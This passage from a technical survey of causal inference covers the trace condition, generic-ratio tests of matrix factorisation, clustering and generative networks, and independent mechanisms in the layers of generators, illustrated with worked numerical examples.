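To find the expected generic contrast, we average UΣUᵀ over all rotations. The result cannot favour any direction, since a further rotation leaves it unchanged, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix I. Rotations also preserve the trace, so the multiple is τ(Σ). The contrast is linear in the covariance matrix, which lets us put this average directly into the formula:

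E_U τ(AUΣUᵀAᵀ) = τ(A · τ(Σ)I · Aᵀ) = τ(Σ) τ(AAᵀ).

The genericity equation therefore becomes

τ(AΣAᵀ) ≈ τ(Σ) τ(AAᵀ),

which Janzing and colleagues call the trace condition. It requires the mechanism to amplify the actual cause about as much as it would amplify a cause that varies equally in all directions.

For example, suppose the cause has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, so Σ = diag(4, 1), and the mechanism A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The effect then has variances 16 and 1, which average 8.5. Both τ(Σ) and τ(AAᵀ) are 2.5, so the mean of this average variance over all rotations of the cause is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The table compares this cause with two rotated versions.

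| Cause | Variances of the effect | Average variance | Generic ratio | Correlation between the cause's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, diag(4, 1) | 16 and 1 | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Axes swapped, diag(1, 4) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 10 and 2.5 | 6.25 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the aligned case, the mechanism amplifies exactly the direction in which the cause varies most. With the axes swapped, it amplifies the weaker direction by just enough to make the two variances equal. Both would be odd coincidences if nobody had matched the mechanism to the cause. Only the cause with correlated coordinates satisfies the trace condition exactly. If the causes are Gaussian, the two that fail the condition have statistically independent coordinates, so genericity is a different criterion from statistical independence of the factors.

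With two coordinates, however, failing the test is only weak evidence against a model. Rotating the cause by an angle θ gives a ratio of 1 + 0.36 cos 2θ. Values near the extremes of 0.64 and 1.36 are the most common, and only about 18 per cent of rotations give a ratio within 0.1 of one. The test becomes stricter with more coordinates. Suppose half of n coordinates have variance 4 and the other half variance 1, and the mechanism doubles half of them. Over random rotations, the standard deviation of the ratio is about 0.25 for two coordinates, 0.025 for twenty and 0.005 for a hundred. With twenty coordinates, a perfectly aligned cause would still have a ratio of 1.36, but this is more than fourteen standard deviations from the average.

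Janzing and colleagues stated a general theorem of this kind, but their proof had a gap. They applied a concentration result to each column of the random rotation separately, without allowing for the number of columns. Jambulapati, Hasson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data*, point out that this argument only supports a failure probability about n times as large as the one claimed. Their repaired proof treats the rotation as a whole. If the effect has m coordinates, and β_i and γ_i are the eigenvalues of AᵀA and Σ, then

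|τ(AUΣUᵀAᵀ) − τ(Σ) τ(AAᵀ)| ≤ (ε/m) √(Σ_i β_i²γ_i²)

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−κnε²), where κ is a constant and the Σ_i under the root denotes a sum. This limit is tighter than the original one by a factor of at least about √m. The difference is visible in the example, where the standard deviation falls roughly in proportion to n. The original theorem would have promised only a fall in proportion to √n.

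### Inferring the direction of causation

If A is invertible and there is no noise, X = A⁻¹Y describes the data as well as Y = AX. Janzing and colleagues use the trace condition to decide between the two. If X varies equally in all directions, with covariance I, then Y has covariance AAᵀ. If Y caused X, the mechanism A⁻¹ would exactly cancel the uneven variation of Y, and that would need an explanation.

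For other causes, the two generic ratios still constrain each other. When X and Y have the same number of coordinates,

ratio(X → Y) × ratio(Y → X) = 1 / (τ(AAᵀ) τ((AAᵀ)⁻¹)).

The right-hand side involves the average of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ and the average of their reciprocals. The product of these averages exceeds one unless the eigenvalues are all equal, which means the mechanism amplifies every direction equally. Otherwise, the two ratios cannot both be one, and if the true direction has a ratio near one, the wrong direction has a ratio clearly below one.

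For the mechanism diag(2, 1), the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Their average is 2.5 and the average of their reciprocals is 0.625, so the product of the two ratios is 1/(2.5 × 0.625) = 0.64. When the cause is rotated by 45 degrees, the ratio is 1 in the true direction and 0.64 in the wrong one. For the aligned cause, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.47. Janzing and colleagues choose the direction whose ratio is closer to 1 on a logarithmic scale, which is still the true direction here. With the axes swapped, the ratios are 0.64 and 1, so the rule gives the wrong direction. Over all rotations of this cause, the rule is right about 69 per cent of the time. It does better in high dimensions, where concentration makes ratios as low as 0.64 in the true direction very rare.

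Janzing and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with very little noise, where it worked reliably with as few as five dimensions and ten samples. They then altered 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits with random local filters or an ordinary blur. The task was to decide which set contained the originals. In 100 such tests, the method was right 94 times, undecided four times and wrong twice. A filter chosen at random does not depend on the digits, so these tests satisfy the assumption about independent choice almost by construction. They do show that the method works on digit images, even though the covariance matrices of those images were not drawn from a rotation-invariant prior.

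Without noise, choosing the direction with the larger ratio always gives the same answer as choosing the direction whose ratio is closer to 1, and several later papers choose the larger. One difficulty with noise is that these rules can disagree. Janzing and colleagues prove that the ratio in the wrong direction exceeds 1 if the mechanism is a pure rotation and the noise is equally strong in every direction. For example, if the cause has variances 4 and 1, the mechanism changes nothing and the noise has variance 1 in each component, the ratio is 1 in the true direction and about 1.19 in the wrong one, so only the "closer to 1" rule chooses correctly.

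Noise also makes A hard to estimate. Jambulapati and colleagues simulated causes with 40 dimensions and 100 samples, and found that an earlier estimator of the ratio consistently failed under even modest noise. At one low noise level, it pointed strongly in the wrong direction. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients in the estimate of A, restored the correct answer for penalties between about 0.001 and 0.1. The penalty is still hard to choose because the best value depends on the unknown eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix. Their theory bounds the errors of the numerator and of part of the denominator, but not the error of the ratio.

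The estimator that failed comes from *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (Zscheischler, Janzing and Zhang, 2012). It was designed for data with fewer samples than dimensions, which are too few to estimate A well. The paper shows that, without noise, a corrected ratio still tends to one in the true direction as the dimensions and the samples increase together. It also turns the comparison into a significance test, which rotates the estimated covariance matrix of the supposed cause many times and records the contrast each time. The test rejects the causal direction if the actual contrast is more extreme than nearly all of the recorded values. Under similar symmetry assumptions, a hidden common cause of X and Y leads the test to reject both directions, so rejecting both can indicate that neither variable causes the other or that the assumptions are wrong.

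They tried it on four pairs of climate variables whose causal direction seems clear. Each of the 500 runs used 300 randomly chosen places on land as the dimensions and 68 monthly values as the samples. The significance level was 1 per cent.

| Presumed true direction | How often the test rejected it | How often it rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → soil moisture | 1% | 100% |
| Rain → humidity | 99% | 100% |
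| Downward long-wave radiation → air temperature | 7% | 100% |
| Sunlight → upward long-wave radiation | 87% | 100% |

In these data, a direction that survives the test is very likely the true one, but a rejection carries little information. Zscheischler and colleagues suspect that a common cause explains the failure for humidity and that feedback explains the failure for sunlight. Results were similar for water levels along the Rhine. Levels at 23 upstream cities must influence those at 23 downstream cities, yet the test mostly rejected both directions, perhaps because the same rain falls on both stretches of the river. Comparing the two ratios directly, without the test, usually gave the right direction. Real causes and mechanisms often look somewhat tuned to each other, though less so in the true direction than in the reverse.

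The same reasoning covers other kinds of data. *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems* (2015) uses a criterion called spectral independence for time series and obtains it as a limit of the trace condition. Information-geometric causal inference expresses a related condition through distances between probability distributions.

### Matrix factorisation and clustering

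Besserve and colleagues also use genericity to assess whether an unsupervised method has found the right components when the cause is unobserved. One such method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each data point as a sum of components with non-negative weights. For example, each picture in a collection might combine a few basic patterns at varying brightness. Several factorisations can fit the same data, and some blend the true components.

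Here the generic group consists of permutations, which only rearrange the entries. Rotations would be unsuitable because they can make non-negative entries negative.

A small invented example shows how such a test can expose a wrong factorisation. Suppose that four-pixel pictures are sums αa + βb of the patterns a = (2, 2, 0, 0) and b = (2, 0, 2, 0), with α ≥ β ≥ 0. Every picture then also equals (α − β)a + β(a + b), so the patterns a and a + b explain the pictures equally well, again with non-negative weights. Let the contrast be the sum of the squared pixel values when both patterns have weight 1. For a and b, the contrast is 24, and its average over random shuffles of one pattern's pixels is also 24, so the ratio is 1. For a and a + b, the contrast is 56 and the average is 48, a ratio of 1.17. This ratio is above 1 because a + b contains a, so the two overlap more than unrelated patterns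 would.

Besserve and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2,000 simulations with five components, using two factorisation algorithms. Because the true components are known in a simulation, the generic ratio can be compared with the actual quality of a factorisation. The simulations do not show whether the components of real data look generic under permutations. In photographs of faces, for instance, the eyes and the mouth occupy different pixels. Two patterns that never overlap, such as (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2), have a ratio of 0.67 in the example above, so a correct separation of a face into its parts would look suspicious under the test.

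The second application is to Gaussian mixtures, which model data as a set of clusters, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The transformations rotate the cluster means without changing the clusters' shapes. If the clusters' positions are unrelated to their shapes, the rotation should make little difference. Besserve and colleagues ran 800 simulations with five clusters in 20 dimensions.

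Random rotations can detect when an algorithm has cut one long cluster in half. Suppose the cluster has variance 4 along one axis and variance 1 along the other 19. The means of the two halves then lie along the long axis, and each half still has a larger variance in that direction, about 1.45, than in the others. The contrast here is the squared distance between the means, measured relative to the variance of the halves in that direction. It is about 0.70 times its average over random rotations. Individual random rotations in 20 dimensions typically give ratios within about 0.02 of one, so the positions of the halves reveal that they came from the same cluster.

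Twenty dimensions are enough for concentration to help, but many real clustering problems have too few. Real clusters may also have related positions and shapes for causal reasons. If a disease raises one blood value and makes it vary more from patient to patient, the cluster of patients will be shifted along its longest direction. The analysis would then flag a correct clustering. Besserve and colleagues present both studies as direct applications of their framework to machine learning, but simulations can support that view only for data with the same symmetry.

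### Adversarial networks as a test of genericity

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent values into artificial data, such as images, and the discriminator scores how real an image looks. Besserve and colleagues interpret this as a genericity test in which the generator is the mechanism and the discriminator supplies the contrast. Training reduces the difference between the scores of real and generated images, which brings the contrast of the real data closer to the expected generic contrast.

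In this case, however, the expected generic contrast is just the discriminator's average score over generated samples. To see why, suppose the latent values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the group shifts each of them by a random amount, with values that pass 1 starting again at 0. A random shift turns any latent point z into a uniformly random point. Applying a random transformation to z and running the generator is therefore the same as drawing a new sample:

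E_g C(mgz) = E_z C(mz).

The genericity equation then concerns only whether the generated images look real. For one discriminator, it requires the real images to receive the average score of generated images. If it holds for every possible discriminator, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

Rotating independent factors through a Gaussian produces spurious solutions. Every discriminator gives such a generator the same average score as the true one, so both satisfy the equation equally well. The adversarial reading therefore does not help to choose between them, though it connects two areas of research and suggests that a discriminator could serve as a contrast learned from data instead of one designed by a researcher. A test that could distinguish equally well-fitting generators would have to transform only part of the generator's input or something inside the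 generator, so that the transformed outputs are more than new samples.

### The choice of group and contrast

The main objection to the framework is that the data do not determine the group or the contrast, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. The example with covariance diag(4, 1) and mechanism diag(2, 1) illustrates this problem.

If we replace the average variance of the effect with the determinant of its covariance matrix, rotating the cause never changes the contrast, so the generic ratio is one at every angle and every model satisfies the condition. Other contrasts differ less sharply from the trace. Jambulapati and colleagues study the family τ((AΣAᵀ)ᵖ), which is the ordinary trace contrast for p = 1. For p = 2, the ratio is 1.91 for the aligned cause, 0.24 for the swapped cause, and 0.92 for the cause rotated by 45 degrees, which satisfied the trace condition exactly.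 Jambulapati and colleagues prove concentration for the whole family and think the higher powers may be useful when a few directions dominate the covariance matrix, but they leave the experiments to future work.

The choice of group matters just as much. If the group contains only sign changes, every transformation leaves the covariance matrix diag(4, 1) unchanged, and the aligned model passes. The units of measurement can also decide the outcome. Suppose we record the first coordinate of the cause in units half as large, so that its values double and its variance becomes 16. The mechanism that produces the same effect is now the identity matrix, and the generic ratio falls from 1.36 to 1, although only the units have changed. Rotations mix the coordinates, so they are a sensible choice only if the coordinates have comparable scales.

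Janzing and colleagues anticipated that other groups and contrasts would be possible, and they say that prior knowledge about the data should determine the group. They suggest permutations of the coordinates as one option and translations for time series. In Bayesian terms, the researcher commits to a symmetry of the prior without specifying the prior itself. They also note that the trace condition can hold approximately without random rotations. Suppose Σ and A are both diagonal, and the variances of the cause and the gains of the mechanism are drawn independently of each other. When there are many coordinates, the average of their products is close to the product of their averages by the law of large numbers, so the trace condition approximately holds.

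Besserve and colleagues went further in 2021 by treating the group as an assumption that one can check and correct. They tested this on the time-series version, in which random shifts along the frequency axis replace rotations. Shifts are reasonable if signals typically have similar power at all frequencies, but the power of electrical brain signals falls steeply as frequency rises. Whitening corrects this by filtering the signals so that their average power is about the same at every frequency.

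Besserve and colleagues applied this correction to recordings from two connected areas of the rat hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, where anatomy indicates that CA3 drives CA1. Before whitening, the ratios in the true direction were widely spread, and the method found the true direction in 69.0 per cent of cases on average. After whitening, the ratios clustered around one and the success rate rose to 82.8 per cent. The correction didn't use the known direction, because they computed the average power from the recordings of both areas together. The result is good evidence that a mismatch between group and data can explain failures of the method, and that researchers can sometimes correct the mismatch.

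Whitening must use an average over many signals. If we whitened a single cause by its own covariance matrix or power spectrum, it would become uniform. Every transformation in the group would then leave it unchanged, and any mechanism would have a ratio of one. A researcher with only one cause therefore has no independent way to check the group.

Some methods test for fine-tuning without using a group. *Vector Causal Inference between Two Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2022) is based on the idea that conditioning on the cause should not create new dependencies among the parts of the effect. In a simple linear model, new dependencies could arise only if the mechanism's coefficients had exactly cancelled a correlation in the noise. The method also works for nonlinear relations, which the trace method does not cover, although the trace method performed about as well as the newer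 methods in linear Gaussian simulations. Instead of using a group, the proof assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and that all arrows between the two sets of variables point the same way. The method also requires observations of both the cause and the effect.

In a latent-variable model, the cause is unobserved and its distribution is partly a matter of convention. Many deep generative models draw their latent factors from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, which rotations leave unchanged. Rotating the input therefore leaves the output distribution unchanged too, so every mixing function has a generic ratio of exactly one for every contrast of the output distribution. A test based on random rotations of the input cannot rule out any such generator. A useful test has to apply the transformations where the distribution is not symmetric by design, for example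 to the signals between layers of the network.

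## Independence between the layers of a generator

Besserve and colleagues ended their 2017 paper with the suggestion that a network's intermediate layers, and not only its input, should satisfy genericity. They worked this out in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, the paper with the pink-haired faces. There, Besserve and colleagues divide a generator into two steps,

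V = f1(Z) and X = f2(V),

and read them as a causal chain Z → V → X. Z is the latent input, which has a fixed distribution, and X is the generated data. V is the output of a hidden layer, and nobody observes it. In a deep network, any hidden layer can play this role.

The theory assumes that the real process has the same form, with true functions f1\* and f2\*, that training has found a pair of functions that fits the data distribution perfectly, and that different weights always give different functions. These assumptions leave open whether changing one of the fitted layers has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the real process.

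### When the data determine the composition but not the layers

Suppose the first layer, f1, multiplies its input by 2 and the second, f2, multiplies its input by 3. We can learn from the data that the whole generator multiplies by 6, but layers that multiply by 1 and 6 would produce the same data. Besserve and colleagues call the true pair of layers functionally identifiable if the data distribution determines the composition f2∘f1. Structural identifiability is the stronger property that the data distribution determines f1 and f2 individually.

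The Darmois construction and the rotation through a Gaussian change the composition itself, so they already violate functional identifiability. The layered theory assumes that the composition is known and addresses only the remaining ambiguity, so it does not solve this problem.

The solution set contains every pair in the model class that reproduces the data distribution. We can construct part of it from the true pair. Let ω be an invertible map from the space of V to itself. If the first layer undoes ω and the second layer applies it, the two changes cancel:

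(f2\*∘ω) ∘ (ω⁻¹∘f1\*) = f2\*∘f1\*.

The new pair (ω⁻¹∘f1\*, f2\*∘ω) fits the data as well as the true pair if the network can represent both new layers. Besserve and colleagues write Ω for the set of maps ω that can be inserted this way into any pair in the class.

By their Proposition 1, there are no other solutions if both layers are invertible and the true pair is functionally identifiable. For the proof, suppose (f1, f2) fits the data. Then f2∘f1 = f2\*∘f1\*. Setting ω = f1\*∘f1⁻¹ gives f1 = ω⁻¹∘f1\* and f2 = f2\*∘ω, so the pair has the required form.

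This argument needs a condition that is missing from the proposition. The map ω has to belong to Ω, so it must turn every permitted layer into a permitted layer, not just the two in question. For example, if each layer can only multiply by 1 or by 2, then "1, then 2" and "2, then 1" have the same composition. The ω that connects them halves its input, and inserting it into other pairs can produce a layer that multiplies by 4. So Ω contains only the identity, but there are two solutions. The proposition holds when a layer can be any invertible map of a given kind, such as any invertible matrix.

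Without invertible layers, the solution set can be much larger. Many image generators expand a short latent vector into a large picture, so V occupies only a small part of its space. A flexible second layer can map points outside that part to anything without affecting the data. An intervention that moves V into the unused region could therefore have almost any result.

### Agreement under a group of interventions

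Since a perfect fit leaves Ω undetermined, Besserve and colleagues ask for less than identification. They ask that the fitted model make the right predictions for a stated range of interventions. The researcher chooses a group G of transformations that act on the first layer, and the G-extrapolated class of a pair is the set of distributions that these interventions produce:

M(f1, f2) = {distribution of f2((g·f1)(Z)) : g in G}.

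Here g·f1 is the first layer transformed by g. A fitted pair is G-equivalent to the true pair if both have the same extrapolated class.

This weaker requirement is reasonable for someone who wants predictions. Ordinary identifiability also ignores some differences between models, and G-equivalence ignores exactly those that leave the chosen extrapolations unchanged. Its strictness depends on the group G. If G contains only the identity, every pair that fits the data is equivalent to the true one. The definition also compares the two classes as whole sets, so in principle, a transformation in the fitted model could correspond to a different transformation in the real process.

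Nobody can check G-equivalence without knowing the true extrapolated class. Besserve and colleagues therefore fall back on the generic ratio, with the random transformation now placed between the layers:

ρ(f1, f2) = φ(distribution of f2(f1(Z))) / E_g φ(distribution of f2((g·f1)(Z))).

Here φ is the contrast, and G is again a compact group. A pair is G-generic with respect to φ if the ratio is 1, or in practice close to 1.

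Equivalence implies genericity if φ has the same value for every distribution in the true extrapolated class. An equivalent pair has the same class, so the numerator and denominator of the ratio both equal that value. Under this condition, a ratio other than 1 rules out equivalence to the true pair, but a ratio of 1 doesn't establish it, because many different classes can have the same average contrast. Nobody has observed the true extrapolated class, so the condition has to be justified from background knowledge.

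### The eye generator

The main example in the paper is a generator that draws a pair of eyes. Z is a dark image with a single lit pixel in a random position. Both layers are convolutions, each with a small pattern called a kernel. A convolution puts a copy of the kernel at every lit pixel, scales it by that pixel's brightness, and adds up the copies. The first kernel, k1, consists of two dots and sets the distance between the eyes. The second, k2, is the shape of one eye. The convolutions are circular, so whatever leaves the image on the right comes back on the left.

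Faces differ in the distance between the eyes, so a natural intervention is to stretch k1 and leave k2 alone. Stretching an ordinary image pushes some pixels over the edge, so the stretch cannot be undone. Besserve and colleagues avoid this by multiplying positions modulo a prime number. On a ring of 13 pixels, numbered from 0 to 12, stretching by a factor of 2 moves the content of pixel 3 to pixel 6 and the content of pixel 7 to pixel 1, because 14 leaves a remainder of 1. Stretching by 7 undoes this, since 2 × 7 is 14, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1. With a prime number of pixels, here 13, all 12 non-zero factors have inverses and together they form a group. On a ring of 12 pixels, doubling would have no inverse, because it would send pixels 0 and 6 both to pixel 0.

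(The original model has 2d − 1 columns for a prime d, and multiplies the positions on each side of the centre separately modulo d. The ring is simpler, and it makes the Fourier argument below exact, which in the original layout it is only approximately.)

Let k1 = (1, 0, 0, 1) and k2 = (2, 1), with zeros at the remaining pixels. If pixel 0 is lit, the image begins 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, and the rest is dark. Doubling the spacing in k1 moves the second dot from pixel 3 to pixel 6, and the image becomes 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1. The two eyes, each drawn as 2, 1, look the same but are farther apart.

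If each kernel can be any invertible one, Proposition 1 applies, and all the solutions come from inserting an invertible kernel into one layer and its inverse into the other. The composition is identifiable only if some positions of the lit pixel are more likely than others, because otherwise rotating the whole picture round the ring would not change the distribution.

For this model, Proposition 2 shows that equivalence under stretching comes close to identification. The argument uses the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a kernel as a sum of waves. The complex number k̂(u) gives the strength and phase of the wave that completes u cycles round the ring. Convolution multiplies these numbers, so the composition has the transform k̂1(u)k̂2(u). Stretching k1 rearranges the values of k̂1 at non-zero frequencies and leaves k̂1(0), the sum of the kernel's pixels, unchanged.

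Now suppose that a fitted pair has the same extrapolated class as the true one. If we add up the composed kernels over all 12 stretches, each non-zero frequency of k1 appears exactly once at every non-zero u. The two sums must agree, so

k̂2(u) · Σ_{v≠0} k̂1(v) = k̂2\*(u) · Σ_{v≠0} k̂1\*(v).

Neither sum depends on u, so as long as both are non-zero, k̂2(u) equals λk̂2\*(u) with the same λ at every non-zero frequency. The pair also fits the original data, so k̂1(u) must equal k̂1\*(u)/λ. Only a scale factor and how the two kernels share the overall brightness remain undetermined. In the original layout, λ can be complex, which also allows one common phase shift.

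Shifting k1 one pixel to the right and k2 one pixel to the left leaves the data unchanged, but even this change fails the test. After doubling, the dots have moved by two pixels and k2 shifts the eyes back by only one, so both eyes are one pixel away from where the true model puts them.

The result is a strong one, but it compares 12 distributions, and a researcher who has only the original images has one.

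### Wrong kernels that fit the data

As a contrast, Besserve and colleagues use the power of the image, averaged over the non-zero frequencies. Moving the eyes farther apart doesn't change it unless they overlap. A single lit pixel contributes a factor of 1 at every frequency, so the contrast is ⟨|k̂1|²|k̂2|²⟩, where the angle brackets denote the average over non-zero frequencies. Averaging over all stretches replaces |k̂1(u)|² by its mean, and the generic ratio becomes

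ρ = ⟨|k̂1|²|k̂2|²⟩ / (⟨|k̂1|²⟩⟨|k̂2|²⟩).

This is the spectral density ratio, a discrete version of the quantity behind spectral independence in time series. It is 1 exactly when the power spectra of the two kernels are uncorrelated across frequencies. Besserve and colleagues point out in their work on time series that this condition is weaker than statistical independence and concerns the parameters of the mechanisms rather than the observed variables.

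All five pairs in the table produce the same image of two eyes (2, 1, 0, 2, 1) when pixel 0 is lit. They differ in what happens when we double the first kernel.

| Pair | k1 | k2 | Image after doubling k1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 1, −1, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, −1, −3, 1, 3, 1 | 0.20 |
| Swapped | 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0.92 |
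| All in k2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| All in k1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 1 |

The mixed pair comes from inserting ω = (1, 1). Its second kernel is the eye convolved with (1, 1), and its first kernel undoes the change. The errors cancel before the intervention but no longer line up after it, and the image turns into alternating bright and dark bands with negative brightness in places. Besserve and colleagues plot a wrong solution for their eye generator that also has periodic interference patterns. The ratio works well for this pair because its value, 0.20, is far from 1.

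It does not work for the other three. Swapping the kernels doesn't change the data because, as *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) explains, composing convolutions of this kind amounts to multiplying polynomials, and the order of the factors doesn't matter. The ratio doesn't change either, since its formula is symmetric in k1 and k2. But stretching the first kernel now pulls each eye apart and leaves the distance between the eyes unchanged. The swapped model still contains the right mechanisms, and stretching its second kernel would give the right faces, but we can't tell from the data which layer to stretch.

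The last two pairs score better than the true one. In one of them, the first layer does nothing, so the intervention has no effect. In the other, the first layer does everything, and the eyes lose their shape as they move apart. A single dot has equal power at all frequencies, so its spectrum is uncorrelated with any other. A network could therefore satisfy the test perfectly by putting the whole picture into one layer. Whitening a single cause creates the same weakness in the time-series version.

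The true pair's ratio is 0.92 rather than 1 because two of the 12 stretches bring the dots next to each other, and the overlapping eyes have more power. The contrast is therefore not quite constant on the true class, and the true pair is only roughly generic. Besserve and colleagues state that the true eye generator is exactly generic, but their proof includes the zero frequency, which the definition of the ratio leaves out. The discrepancy shrinks as the image grows, and on a ring of 101 pixels the same kernels have a ratio of 0.99.

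### How much one number can exclude

On the ring of 13 pixels, an inserted kernel ω has 13 adjustable numbers, so the pairs that fit the data form a 13-dimensional family. G-equivalence leaves two of these dimensions free, the scale factor and the division of brightness. The other 11 affect the extrapolations. Requiring ρ to have one particular value typically removes one dimension and leaves ten. Requiring ρ only to be close to that value restricts the solutions to a region but removes no dimensions. With 101 pixels, 99 dimensions affect the extrapolations, and fixing ρ exactly would still leave 98.

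More ratios of the same kind would help only up to a point. The 12 non-zero frequencies of a real kernel come in six pairs, and the inserted kernel can change both the strength and the phase of each pair. The spectral density ratio, like any other contrast computed from the power spectrum, depends only on the strengths, so the six phases stay free however many of these contrasts we combine. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix on training that further constraints, such as other generic ratios, may be necessary.

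Restricting the layers can exclude far more. Suppose we know that the first kernel occupies at most pixels 0 to 3 and the second at most pixels 0 and 1. In polynomial form, the picture of the two eyes is

(1 + x³)(2 + x) = (1 + x)(1 − x + x²)(2 + x).

The second kernel must be one of the two linear factors, so only two solutions remain, up to scale. One is the true pair, whose ratio is 0.92. The other is k1 = (2, −1, 1, 1) and k2 = (1, 1), whose ratio is 0.63. The ratio now identifies the true pair because there are only two candidates to compare, instead of a 13-dimensional family to search.

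In two dimensions, limiting the kernel sizes alone is usually enough to determine the layers. In *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025) study linear networks in which every kernel extends over more than one pixel in at least two directions. They prove that almost every composed kernel has only one factorisation into layers of the given sizes, up to scale and sometimes the order of the layers. This holds because polynomials in several variables rarely factorise, whereas polynomials in one variable often do. The eye generator can be an exception because its two dots lie in a single row. Their polynomial, 1 + x³, can still be factorised, and part of it can move to the second kernel if that kernel is allowed to be wide enough.

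Nonlinear steps between the layers can have a similar effect even when kernel size is unlimited. If the network squares every pixel of V before the second convolution, an inserted kernel no longer cancels against its inverse. Hendi, Persson and Larfors (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* that for almost all kernels, and for any power of at least 2, only shifts and rescalings remain ambiguous. Their theorem covers circular convolutions and networks of any depth.

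But it assumes that we know the network's output for every possible input. In the eye generator, the input always has exactly one lit pixel, so we can learn only the convolution of k2 with the squared first kernel from the outputs, and this can still be split between the layers in many ways. Hendi and colleagues also treat a single kernel per layer, while the layers of an image generator usually combine many. Still, the eye generator's enormous solution set is due in large part to its linear layers and unrestricted kernels, so we can't assume it is typical of all deep generators.

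### Interventions outside the group

Stretching works for the eye generator because two dots remain two dots whatever the factor. It would work less well for a more detailed first kernel. On the ring of 13 pixels, a factor of 5 sends neighbouring pixels 1, 2 and 3 to 5, 10 and 2, so a line drawn in k1 would break into scattered points. Most of the 12 factors scramble shapes like this. The average in the generic ratio would then cover images that no plausible change to a face could produce.

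The group can act on part of a layer, as in the experiment with pink hair, but it cannot include a hard intervention. Setting V to a constant erases its previous value, and no transformation can restore it. For the same reason, the group cannot include removing one eye by setting one dot of k1 to zero, or silencing one of the two speakers at the party.

Shifts of V form a group because adding a constant is invertible. If the shifts can be arbitrarily large, the group is not compact, so the extrapolated class is still defined but the generic ratio is not. In 2017 Besserve and colleagues mentioned semigroups, whose transformations need not have inverses, as a possible extension. Semigroups would let the theory include hard interventions, but it would need a new way to choose transformations at random, because the uniform distribution it uses comes from the group structure.

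## Independence among the influences of the latent factors

Gresele and colleagues treat the mixing function as a single step and compare the influences of the latent factors with one another, rather than transforming a generator's input or a hidden layer. They call this approach independent mechanism analysis. They start from a negative result about an older criterion, which compares the distribution of a cause with a nonlinear mechanism.

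### A criterion that any mechanism can pass

Information-geometric causal inference is a method for deciding which of two variables is the cause when each is an exact, invertible function of the other. Suppose the cause c lies in the unit cube and has density p, and the effect is f(c). If J(c) is the Jacobian of f, the criterion is

∫ log|det J(c)| p(c) dc − ∫ log|det J(c)| dc = 0.

The first integral averages the logarithmic change in volume over the actual distribution of causes, and the second averages it over the whole cube with equal weight. Their difference is the covariance between p(c) and log|det J(c)| when c is uniform. If this covariance is zero, the causes do not tend to concentrate where the mechanism stretches or compresses space.

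For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y = X². In the direction from X to Y, the two integrals are equal. In the opposite direction, the cause would be Y, with density 1/(2√y), and the mechanism would be the square root, whose slope is also 1/(2√y). The average log slope is 0.31 when weighted by the density of Y and −0.19 when weighted uniformly over the interval, a difference of 0.50. If Y caused X, this match between the density of the cause and the slope of the mechanism would need an explanation.

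For increasing functions f from the unit interval onto itself, *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes a decision rule that selects X as the cause if the average of log f′(x) over the observed values is negative. In the example, this average is −0.31. The rule works because the slope of such a function averages 1 over the interval, so the logarithm of the slope has a negative average unless the function is the identity. If the cause is not tuned to the function, the average over the data should also be negative.

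*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) expresses the assumption as a form of orthogonality between distributions, which Gresele and colleagues spell out as a version of Pythagoras' theorem. This version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to compare each distribution with a uniform one. If the criterion holds, the effect's divergence from uniform is the sum of the cause's divergence and the divergence that the mechanism would produce from a uniform cause. In the wrong direction of the example, these two terms are 0.31 and 0.19, so the supposed effect X should have a divergence of 0.50. Its divergence is 0 because the irregularities of the supposed cause and mechanism cancel, which makes X exactly uniform.

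In practice, the method requires low noise and a strongly nonlinear relation, according to *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014). Nonlinearity is needed because a linear function has the same Jacobian determinant everywhere, so the criterion holds for any distribution of the cause and in both directions.

A more serious problem is that the criterion does not make nonlinear models identifiable when the cause is unobserved. If p is uniform, the two integrals are identical for any f, so every mechanism satisfies the criterion. The Darmois construction always produces uniform factors, so it also satisfies the criterion, even when its factors mix the true ones. Mapping these factors to a Gaussian, rotating them, and mapping them back leaves them uniform, which gives infinitely many more spurious solutions that satisfy the criterion. This is the argument behind Proposition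 3.1 of Gresele and colleagues.

The criterion cannot usefully exclude even one spurious solution. We can turn any model with independent factors into one with uniform factors by replacing each factor with its percentile and adjusting the mixing function to match. The new model always satisfies the criterion, and it counts as equivalent to the original because identifiability is defined only up to such changes. As with random rotations of a generator's input, the criterion fails because we are free to choose an uninformative latent distribution.

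### Perpendicular influences

Gresele and colleagues therefore look for independence inside the mixing function. They postulate that nobody has tuned the speakers' positions at the party to one another or to the acoustics and the microphones. The influence of factor i at a point z is the column ∂f/∂z_i of the Jacobian, and the postulate of independent mechanism analysis is that

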